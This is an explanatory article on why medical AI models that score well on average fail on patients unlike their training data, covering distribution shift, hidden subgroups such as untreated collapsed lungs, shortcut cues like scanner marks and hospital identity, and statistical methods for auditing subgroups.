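# Brittleness in medical AI: why models that are accurate on average fail on patients unlike their training data

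## What does it mean to call an accurate medical AI brittle?

A medical AI model is a computer program that uses patterns in data from earlier patients to estimate something about a new one, such as whether a scan shows cancer or how likely an infection is. Hospitals already use such programs, mostly for narrow jobs. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes radiology programs that run in the background, process scans as they arrive and move those that may show a brain haemorrhage or collapsed lung up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Other models turn the entries in a patient's record into a risk score, and large language models answer medical questions in ordinary prose.

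Models of all these kinds can do well in tests and then fail on patients who differ, sometimes in ways a doctor would hardly notice, from those in the training data. This is usually called brittleness, and the complaint is not new. The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* lists it as a common problem of expert systems, an older kind of program that often covered only a very narrow field, such as one disease.

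Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of this worry about modern medical AI in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. They used a framework from general AI safety research to predict which problems hospitals would meet first. These included a mismatch between training data and real patients, predictions that nobody can inspect, and programs that give an answer when they have no good basis for one. By April 2025 the article had 680 academic citations and 26 in policy documents, according to BMJ's *Impact Stories in Healthcare Sciences & Services*.

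### From labelled cases to a decision

The developers of a diagnostic classifier start with scans or records of past patients, each labelled with the right answer, ideally from a more reliable source than the scan itself, such as a biopsy. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual division of these cases into three sets. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels in the training set. During training, the developers check the model's performance on a validation set to see whether it is merely memorising its training cases. They hold back a test set until the end and normally report the model's performance on that set. The reported figure can still be too high if they return to the same test set after every revision.

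The finished model produces a score, usually a probability. Someone then has to make a medical judgement about the decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing more extensive surgery. Adopting this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman with cancer.

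The researchers applied ADNEX to 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. At the 10% threshold it flagged 414 of the 434 and missed 20. Of the 460 women with benign tumours it cleared 296 and flagged 164. Most of the common measures come straight out of these four counts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of sick patients whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy patients (here, women with benign tumours) whom it clears: 296 of 460, or 64%.
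- **Accuracy** is the share of all patients whom it sorts correctly: 710 of 894, or 79%.

A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 missed cancers but raise more false alarms, so all three figures depend on the threshold as well as the model. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Two women with cancer and five without make ten such pairs, and if the woman with cancer has the higher score in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Random scoring would give 0.5, and ADNEX reached 0.91.

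However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though no woman would then reach the threshold for surgery. Calibration is whether the probabilities themselves are right. Of 100 patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. Despite its good AUROC, ADNEX underestimated the risk here. The women had 434 cancers, 23% more than the roughly 353 its probabilities implied.

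It also matters where the test patients come from. If developers have 1,000 patients from one hospital, train on 800 and test on the other 200, that is internal validation. Testing on patients from a hospital in another city, or from a later period as with ADNEX, is external validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two parts of a random split "independent", since both come from the same source. They also dislike the phrase "a validated model", because performance varies between places and periods. A good result in one outside hospital is evidence about that hospital and others like it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* takes the same view.

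### Three ways for patients to differ from the training data

The training distribution is the mix of patients, machines, clinical practices and labels that the training data represent. Distribution shift is any difference between that mix and the data the model is now used on. If *X* is the model's input (an image, a set of blood results) and *Y* is the diagnosis, shift can occur in *P(X)*, how often each kind of input occurs; *P(Y)*, how often the disease occurs; or *P(Y|X)*, the probability of disease given the input.

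Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. In the notation of *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, changes, while the probability of each outcome given the input, *P(Y|X)*, stays the same. The usual causes are new scanners and new kinds of patients. Challen and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing eye disease that worked on scans from one machine but not from another until its developers added a step to make the two kinds of scan alike, even though the disease doesn't depend on the scanner. Some covariate shifts are harmless in principle. Castro and colleagues note that when only the mix of patients changes, a predictor that is right in one population is equally right in the other. But this is guaranteed only if the training data covered the kinds of patients the model now sees.

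How common the disease is, *P(Y)*, can also change while its appearance, *P(X|Y)*, stays the same. This is called prevalence shift. Challen and colleagues describe a study in which acute kidney injury became less common over the years and models that predicted it produced more false positives. If ADNEX were used on 1,000 women of whom only 100 had cancer, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag about 95 women with cancer and 321 without, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. In the original group, where almost half the women had cancer, nearly three in four were correct.

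The hardest case is a change in *P(Y|X)*, when the same findings no longer point to the same disease. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the best-known example in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used alert for sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper attributes this to the pandemic changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the hospital acted after nurses complained of too many alerts. Dataset shift could explain the excess, but even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and more than a quarter of patients in hospital in that first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*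 gives a simpler, hypothetical case: a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination would badly overestimate them afterwards.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Developers can often deal with a change in prevalence by rescaling the model's outputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) report in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the same rescaling may make matters much worse when the real cause is a new scanner. But both causes can change the outputs in similar ways.

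### When a loss of accuracy counts as brittleness

A model can get worse under distribution shift without being brittle. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to admissions from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients in the later period, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. This decline is worth fixing, but it looks more like modest deterioration than failure.

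A medical AI is brittle if its reliability drops sharply after a change that would barely trouble a competent clinician. An eye specialist can usually read a scan from an unfamiliar machine, so a model that cannot is brittle. But COVID-19 confused many doctors in the spring of 2020, so it seems harsh to call a sepsis model brittle because the new disease made it less reliable.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, takes brittleness to mean that a system works well within some bounds and poorly outside them, and doubts both parts of that description. Even within their bounds, the best image classifiers of the time erred more than once in a hundred uses, far more often than standards for safety-critical systems usually allow. Outside the bounds, Lohn argues, performance declines gradually, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of humans. This is a fair objection to the idea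 that AI fails abruptly, but it does less to answer the medical worry, because average accuracy can decline gradually while the model fails abruptly for individual patients. If a hospital replaces its scanners one by one and the model cannot read images from the new ones, overall accuracy declines smoothly over months, even though the first patient scanned on a new machine already gets a useless reading.

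Three other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with brittleness. Ordinary error is a mistake on patients like those in the training data. A model with 95% sensitivity will miss about five of every hundred such patients who are sick, and a hospital can plan for this. Random noise, such as a grainy image or a mistyped blood value, causes mistakes scattered across patients, and repeating the measurement often corrects them. A second scan on the same unfamiliar machine would not correct a brittle model's error. In a deliberate attack, someone alters the input to change the output, whereas a brittle model fails on data nobody has tampered with.

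Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, sorted 274 studies and found that researchers meant eight different things by a "robust" model. Accidental changes to the input, wrong labels, shifts to new populations and deliberate attacks all fell under separate headings. A developer who reports that a model is robust may therefore have tested it on blurred images but never on data from a second hospital. These categories can overlap. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, observe that a careless crop of an image or a few accidentally deleted words can affect a model much as an attack would. They also examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.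 About 31% had no robustness assessment at all, and only about 10% had been tested on data from external sites.

### Right answers by an unsound route

A model can also give the correct answer for a bad reason. For example, a model that reads ultrasound images of ovarian tumours might be trained on images from a hospital where the sonographers (the staff who take the images) put small measuring crosses on tumours that worried them and left most others unmarked. In those images, crosses predict cancer quite well, and nothing in the training procedure stops the model from relying on them. Four women might then fare as follows.

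| | Sound route: the model relies on signs of the disease | Unsound route: the model relies on the crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | Anna has cancer. Her tumour has irregular solid areas, and the model flags her because of them. | Beth has cancer. The model flags her because a sonographer marked her tumour. |
| **Wrong output** | Carla's tumour is benign but has irregular solid areas. The model flags her, as a specialist might have done. | Dora has cancer. Her clinic does not use crosses, and the model clears her. |

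Accuracy distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. Anna and Beth both count as successes, although Beth would have had the same result as Dora at Dora's clinic. Carla's result is the kind of error that any method makes.

Suppose the training hospital tests the model on 100 women with cancer and it flags 90 of them, 60 because of how the tumour looks and 30 only because of the crosses. Its sensitivity is 90%. Further tests on held-out patients from the same hospital will confirm this figure, because their images have crosses too. At Dora's clinic, where the model can't rely on the crosses, its sensitivity is 60%. An external test would reveal the drop only if the outside hospital used crosses differently from the training hospital. If the 30 women also share something that nobody recorded, such as small tumours, the failures will be concentrated in one kind of patient, a pattern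 known as hidden stratification.

The crosses help the model predict the label because they record a trained person's suspicion. But they are still a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, and a model that relies on them mostly repeats the sonographer's opinion. Neither doctors nor developers can easily see inside such a model, a problem known as opacity, so Beth's doctor has no simple way to tell her case from Anna's.

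Something similar may have happened with a real product. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of proprietary software meant to give early warning of sepsis. When researchers restricted it to data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss. The suggested explanation is that the software was picking up doctors' suspicions, which show in the record when they order tests for infection. A model that has learned to use those orders will be right about many patients who are already being treated, but an early warning is most useful for patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

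## How can a good average hide patients on whom the model fails?

A model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, doesn't show whether the cancers it misses are the most dangerous ones. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon describe a hypothetical cancer in which 5% of cases are a rare, aggressive type. Any delay in treating that type drastically shortens life, whereas a short delay makes little difference to the other patients. A model that misses every aggressive case but catches all the others has a sensitivity of 95%. A radiologist who catches every aggressive case but misses a few of the others can have the same sensitivity, so a study comparing the two on that measure would rate them equal.

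The study could tell them apart only if its test data recorded which cancers were aggressive, and most test data have coarser labels. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that the single label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some near its edge. Developers who train and test on that one label never learn how well the model performs on each kind. They face hidden stratification, in which a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups and the model performs better on some than on others. Epidemiologists have long known of a similar problem with ordinary diagnostic tests, which they call spectrum effects.

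### How subgroups add up to an average

Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities in the subgroups:

overall sensitivity = sum over subgroups of (share of the sick patients × sensitivity in that subgroup)

Overall sensitivity weights each subgroup by its share of the sick patients, so a failure in a small subgroup lowers it only slightly. If a subgroup contains 5% of the sick patients and the model's sensitivity there falls from 95% to 45%, overall sensitivity falls by 2.5 points (5% of 50). In a test on 200 sick patients, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

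Oakden-Rayner and colleagues re-examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model had an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures. A radiologist on the team then labelled the fractures by where the bone had broken.

| Location of fracture | Fractures | Sensitivity | Misses (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcapital (just below the head of the thigh bone) | 169 | 98.7% | 2 |
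| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% | 7 |
| Pertrochanteric (lower, where the neck joins the shaft) | 319 | 99.7% | 1 |
| Subtrochanteric (at the top of the shaft) | 29 | 95.7% | 1 |
| All fractures | 643 | 98.1% | 12 |

The last column is approximate because it was calculated by multiplying the counts by the miss rates, and the four locations cover 598 of the 643 fractures. Cervical fractures are about 13% of the total but account for roughly 7 of the 12 misses. The model's sensitivity was 91.1% on cervical fractures and about 99.1% on the other 562, so it was about ten times as likely to miss a cervical fracture as any other. The formula combines these sensitivities into the published average: 0.126 × 0.911 + 0.874 × 0.991 = 0.981.

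This is a mild case. The model still caught nine in ten of both the cervical fractures and the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle, and the AUROCs for these subgroups did not differ significantly from the overall figure. The gap also depends on the decision threshold. At a much lower threshold, where the model clears only half the people without a fracture, it caught practically all the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones. A hospital that knew about the problem could therefore reduce it by accepting more false alarms.

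### Collapsed lungs, treated and untreated

The same paper's chest X-ray result is much more worrying. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The researchers examined a model trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes found that a surprising number of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the researchers measured the model's performance separately on those with and without them.

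The AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure for a model of this type, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. At a threshold that cleared half the X-rays without a collapsed lung, the model missed about 1% of collapsed lungs in patients with drains and 15% in patients without. Its positive results were correct 90% of the time for patients with drains and 60% of the time for patients without.

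About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. These patients were at almost no further risk from the condition, because a doctor had already found and treated it. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and finding one is the main reason to have such a model. If a hospital used the model to move urgent scans up the radiologist's list, the relevant AUROC would be the 0.77 for untreated patients. The overall figure of 0.87 would mostly describe patients who no longer needed the alert. This can happen without carelessness, since the test images reflected the patients with collapsed lungs whom hospitals X-ray. The researchers could easily imagine a regulator approving a model on such evidence.

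The drains may not explain the whole gap, because small untreated collapses are hard to see and radiologists often miss them too. But for a patient with an untreated collapse that the model misses, it makes little difference whether the model was relying on drains (the next section looks at how models come to do this) or the collapse was just hard to see.

A failing subgroup can also be large. The researchers trained another model on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays showing metal implants and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, the gradual wearing out of a joint. Degenerative joint disease was the largest subgroup, at 43% of the abnormal cases. The researchers doubt that this gap would harm anyone, because the disease is seldom unexpected or urgent. The gap is about as wide as the one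 for chest drains, which suggests that the size of a gap is a poor guide to its importance.

### Why models do worse on some subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four reasons a model may fail on a subgroup: the subgroup is rare, its labels are poor, its visual signs are subtle, or it lacks a feature that usually accompanies the diagnosis. They tested rarity and poor labels directly, using CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs of everyday things. The photographs fall into 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones, and the researchers trained a model on the broad classes alone.

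Removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole only from 69% to 65%. Giving wrong labels to a quarter of the mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, but on the broad class that contains them only from 87% to 82%. In both experiments, someone who measured only the broad class would have seen a small decline.

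Poor labels are probably common in medicine, especially for some conditions. Radiologists produced the MURA labels during their normal work, and busy radiologists tend not to mention findings that don't matter. A review by another radiologist found that the original labels had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of degenerative joints. A model trained on those labels has in effect learned from many examples that a degenerative joint is normal.

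The evidence on subtle signs is less direct. Metal implants were only 11% of the abnormal MURA cases and had worse labels than fractures, but the model found them more easily than anything else. Metal is far brighter than bone on an X-ray, so a conspicuous sign can apparently make up for rarity and poor labels. The chest drains illustrate the fourth cause, spurious correlation. These causes tend to occur together in real data. Collapsed lungs without drains were in the minority, were often subtle, and lacked the drain as a cue, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each factor contributed.

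### Three ways of looking for hidden subgroups

The most obvious remedy is fuller labelling, which the paper calls schema completion. Experts list the subgroups that matter, the test data are labelled to match, and developers report the model's performance on each subgroup. A professional body could fix the list in advance so that all developers report on the same subgroups. But the method reveals failures only in subgroups the experts thought of, and new treatments can make the list out of date. It is also expensive. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a collection of skin images with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories that still left out visual subgroups they considered important, and they note that subgroups can always be divided further. They suggest testing only the subgroups on which the model is likely to fail and that are dangerous to miss, such as collapsed lungs without drains.

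Fuller labelling has produced at least one reassuring result. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains. Its AUROC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981, and it did not do meaningfully worse on patients without drains. So hidden stratification is avoidable, at least for a subgroup that developers know about. The evidence is limited because some of the researchers came from the company that makes the model, the test X-rays came from the same population as the training data, and fewer than 70 of the ordinary collapses had no drain. Of the four subgroups tested, the AUROC fell most for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup that the training labels did not cover. That fits the idea that labels help, but collapsed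 lungs are also harder to see when a patient is lying down.

In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. This takes less work than labelling everything, and it can reveal a subgroup that nobody had thought to list. However, it depends on what the expert notices, and a rare subgroup is especially easy to overlook. Even if the model fails on most of its members, they may account for only two or three of the mistakes the expert reviews.

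Clustering automates part of the search. An algorithm groups similar images, and the developers check whether the model makes more mistakes in some groups than in others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the numbers that a model computes just before its final answer. It worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, against 17% in the high-error cluster. But it failed for the bone X-rays. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small to reveal that the model did poorly on these cases.

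Even when a method successfully clusters the images on which a model fails, someone must still work out what those images have in common, and people are not very good at this. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people clusters of everyday photographs on which a model did badly, and asked them to describe the kind of picture it failed on. They then checked each description by testing the model on other pictures that fitted it. Descriptions were correct more often when people saw clusters than when they saw random collections of errors. But a description that fitted most of the pictures in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few, and different people often described the same cluster differently. X-rays are presumably harder to describe than everyday photographs.

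### Fifteen clusters of chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough medical test of clustering so far. The researchers used 223,228 chest X-rays, most of them to train a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The X-rays came with unusually detailed records, including each patient's age, sex, race and other illnesses, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. With these records, the researchers could compare clusters with the subgroups that an ordinary analysis would examine.

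Their algorithm grouped images using a description of each image's appearance, produced by a separate general-purpose image model, and the heart model's own prediction. It learned 15 clusters from about 22,000 images, without using the true diagnoses, and then assigned the images in a separate test set to those clusters. On the test set as a whole, the heart model's accuracy was 0.87, its sensitivity 0.47 and its AUROC about 0.86.

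| Range across subgroups | 15 clusters | Recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images showing an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Sex made almost no difference to the model's sensitivity (0.48 for men and 0.46 for women), and age made only a little more. A developer who checked only these attributes would have concluded that the model worked about equally well for everyone. The differences between clusters suggest that it did not, although the ranges in the table exaggerate the disparity.

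The model is much better at recognising healthy patients than at finding sick ones, so its accuracy drops wherever the disease is common. If its sensitivity were 0.47 and its specificity 0.94 in every cluster, as they are overall, its accuracy would be 0.90 in a cluster where 8% of patients had an enlarged heart and 0.65 in one where 61% did. Disease frequency alone could therefore produce most of the spread in accuracy between clusters. Bissoto and colleagues recognise this problem and point to sensitivity and AUROC, which do not depend directly on how common the disease is.

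Those measures are hard to interpret because the model's predictions helped to form the clusters. The problem is clearest in the cluster called A5, which had the lowest accuracy of all. Its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02, which means the model flagged almost everyone in it. It was also the only subgroup whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. But if someone gathered every image that a model flags, sensitivity in that group would be 100% and specificity zero, however good the model was. The AUROC would probably fall as well, because the easy comparisons between high and low scores would be gone. About 61% of the flags in A5 were correct, which is roughly the rate that the paper's overall figures imply for the whole test set. So A5 may be little more than a collection of the model's positive results, even though it looks like the worst failure in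 the study.

In a cluster called A0, associated with men of high body weight, the model's accuracy was 0.89, slightly above average, but its sensitivity was only 0.10, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. If 8 of every 100 such patients have an enlarged heart, the model finds about one of them and correctly clears about 87 of the other 92. It is then right about 88 patients in 100, even though it misses nearly everyone with the condition. The paper suggests that doctors assess such patients themselves and not rely on the model.

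The researchers could not fully explain some clusters. They looked for recorded attributes that were unusually common in each, and seven of their 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Nothing in the records clearly distinguished cluster A6. Clusters A4 and A14 both contained many tubes and other support devices, yet their sensitivities were 24 points apart. The records may lack whatever explains the difference. A hospital could still send patients in a poorly performing cluster to a specialist without knowing what they have in common, but a developer would struggle to identify what to fix.

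The clusters also depended on the tool used to describe the images. With a model trained on biomedical images, the gaps were about as large but the groups were different. One new cluster consisted of older patients, with a sensitivity of 0.17, and no cluster was linked to body weight any more. A group with many pacemakers appeared with both tools, which makes it more credible than a group that appeared with only one.

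Skin images show a similar mismatch between clusters and recorded attributes. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, sorted them by appearance into seven clusters, which matched patients' sex and age only weakly. One cluster contained no cancers. Across the other six, the AUROC for telling malignant from benign lesions ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. Part of this spread may come from the clustering, since a cancer is harder to tell from a mole that looks much like it than from moles in general.

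### Would a long enough search always find a bad subgroup?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers but object that anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that looks bad. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90% for every kind of patient, and 1,000 sick patients are split at random into 50 groups of 20. The chance that at least one group will show a sensitivity of 75% or lower is about nine in ten, and anyone looking for a failure will pick that group. The same problem affects searches for patients who respond unusually well to a treatment. *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026) warns that these searches tend to produce spurious subgroups even when a treatment works equally well for everyone. As a remedy, it describes running the entire search on simulated data with no real differences to see how often it still finds some.

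This objection is strongest when the search is large. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using records of 60,998 hospital stays. They exhaustively searched 34,716 possible subgroups, each defined by one or two characteristics, and reported 748 on which the model did badly. An ordinary 5% significance test on that many subgroups would flag about 1,700 even if there were no real differences. The 748 also overstate the number of distinct failures, because many of the subgroups contained largely the same patients.

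Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Bissoto and colleagues used it, and sensitivity still differed significantly in 7 of their 15 clusters. Subbaswamy and colleagues applied a related correction to a narrower search and also required each gap to be reasonably large, which left thirteen subgroups. The model did worst on the subgroup of 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.986 for all patients. Some of that drop is expected, because patients are harder to rank by risk when all of them are fairly ill. But the model improved on this group when the researchers trained it on more patients of the same kind, so the search had not picked out the group merely by chance.

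However, these corrections also make real failures harder to detect, especially in small subgroups like the one at the start of this section. If a model misses 10% of cases overall but three of the five cases in a rare subgroup, a result that bad would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. It still would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons.

*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) presents a test of whether a model's predicted risks are badly wrong for any subgroup, without first having to identify that subgroup. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, address the harder case of an auditor who follows hunches from one suspicious subgroup to the next and stops at will. With ordinary significance tests, an auditor who checks the result after every case will eventually report a failure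 in a model that has none.

Their solution treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the model should be right at least 90% of the time in every subgroup above a certain size. The auditor starts with one unit of play money, picks a subgroup, draws a patient from it at random and bets that the true rate there is only 70%. A wrong answer from the model triples the money (0.3 ÷ 0.1), and a right answer shrinks it to seven ninths (0.7 ÷ 0.9). If the model is right exactly 90% of the time, the money stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. Reaching 20 units is therefore as good evidence that the model falls short as an ordinary 5% test would provide, no matter how many subgroups the auditor has already tried. Three wrong answers in a row at the start would be enough, since they turn one unit into 27. In the researchers' experiments, audits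 sometimes reached a sound conclusion after only 20 cases.

A more familiar safeguard is to test on new data, because a group that looks bad only by chance will usually look ordinary in new patients. Bissoto and colleagues had this safeguard, since they formed their clusters on one set of images and measured the model's performance on another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked for chance differently, using their everyday photographs. They shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class to make the subgroups random. The variation in accuracy between subgroups fell by 66% on average, so chance alone would have produced only about a third of the variation they had seen.

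They had no such check for the chest drains, because the radiologist noticed the pattern in the same test images the team then used to measure it. The finding is still convincing because patients without drains made up a fifth of the collapsed lung cases, the gap was wide, and any chest doctor could explain why it might arise and whom it would hurt. It is reasonable to ask for this kind of clinical meaning before acting on a subgroup, though it can mislead when characteristics overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, therefore examined several characteristics together. Architectural distortion, a puckering of the breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer, made a miss more likely even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses.

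The opposite mistake, concluding that a model is safe because a search found nothing, is harder to guard against. Zhou and colleagues warn that passing an audit shows little if the auditor was weak. No method can find a subgroup that is missing from the test data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does very badly on patients with HIV. If the test data include few or none of these patients, the search will not find the failure.

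## How does a model reach the right diagnosis by the wrong route?

A chest X-ray model can learn to look for chest drains without being told to. For each labelled image its developers supply, the training procedure compares the model's predicted probability with the label and calculates a penalty called the loss, which is small if the model gave the correct answer a high probability. The procedure then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss on that image, and repeats this many thousands of times.

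The loss depends only on the predictions and the labels. A model can reduce it by using either a shadow on the lung or a piece of text in the corner of the image, if they help to predict the label, because the calculation doesn't distinguish medical features from other features. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* uses a text label as its example of a shortcut, and this text works the same way as the measuring crosses on the ovarian scans.

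### A scanner mark and a true sign

Suppose a hospital scans equal numbers of sick and healthy people on two scanners, one of which prints a small mark in the corner of every image. Most sick patients go to that scanner, so the mark appears on 95% of the images of sick patients and 5% of the images of healthy ones. The images also show a true sign of the disease, which appears in 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones.

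| What the model uses | Accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy where the mark appears at random | Accuracy where no image has the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark alone | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| The true sign alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Both, combined as well as the training data allow | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Using the true sign as well does not protect the model in the last row, because the mark predicts disease better in the training data. Suppose that data covers 2,000 sick and 2,000 healthy patients, and the mark and the sign vary independently within each group. Of the 370 patients with the mark but not the sign, 285 are sick. Of the 370 with the sign but not the mark, 285 are healthy. The model is therefore right most often if it follows the mark whenever the two cues disagree. The sign still shifts its probabilities, but its yes-or-no answers are the same as those of a model that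 uses only the mark. In a hospital without marks, it calls every patient healthy, including those who are sick.

Training also favors the mark from the start. The simplest kind of model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. If all the weights start at zero, the first adjustment to each is proportional to the difference between the shares of sick and healthy patients who have that feature. This difference is 90 percentage points for the mark and 70 for the sign. Once the model can predict most labels from the mark, few errors remain to increase the sign's weight. Deep networks are more complicated, but a printed mark is presumably also easier for them to detect than a faint shadow.

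*RoentMod* describes three well-established sources of shortcuts in chest X-rays: differences between hospitals or wards, patient characteristics such as age and sex that a model can estimate from the image, and medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health. The model's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from a third, in Indiana.

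The researchers also split the first test set by hospital, and the result was more revealing than the drop. The AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, so the model seemed much better on the two hospitals together than on either one.

This is possible because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. AUROC measures how often a model scores a sick patient above a healthy one, and in nearly three quarters of these pairs the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that scores everyone at Mount Sinai above everyone at the NIH gets all those pairs right without any information about the lungs. When tested, this rule had an AUROC of 0.861.

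A model can use the rule only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. The researchers trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right were a strong clue, but covering them would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

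A model trained and used in a single hospital may still learn a shortcut. Another network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai without error into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict it. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

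A network's ability to recognise a hospital does not prove that a pneumonia model relies on it. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
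|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

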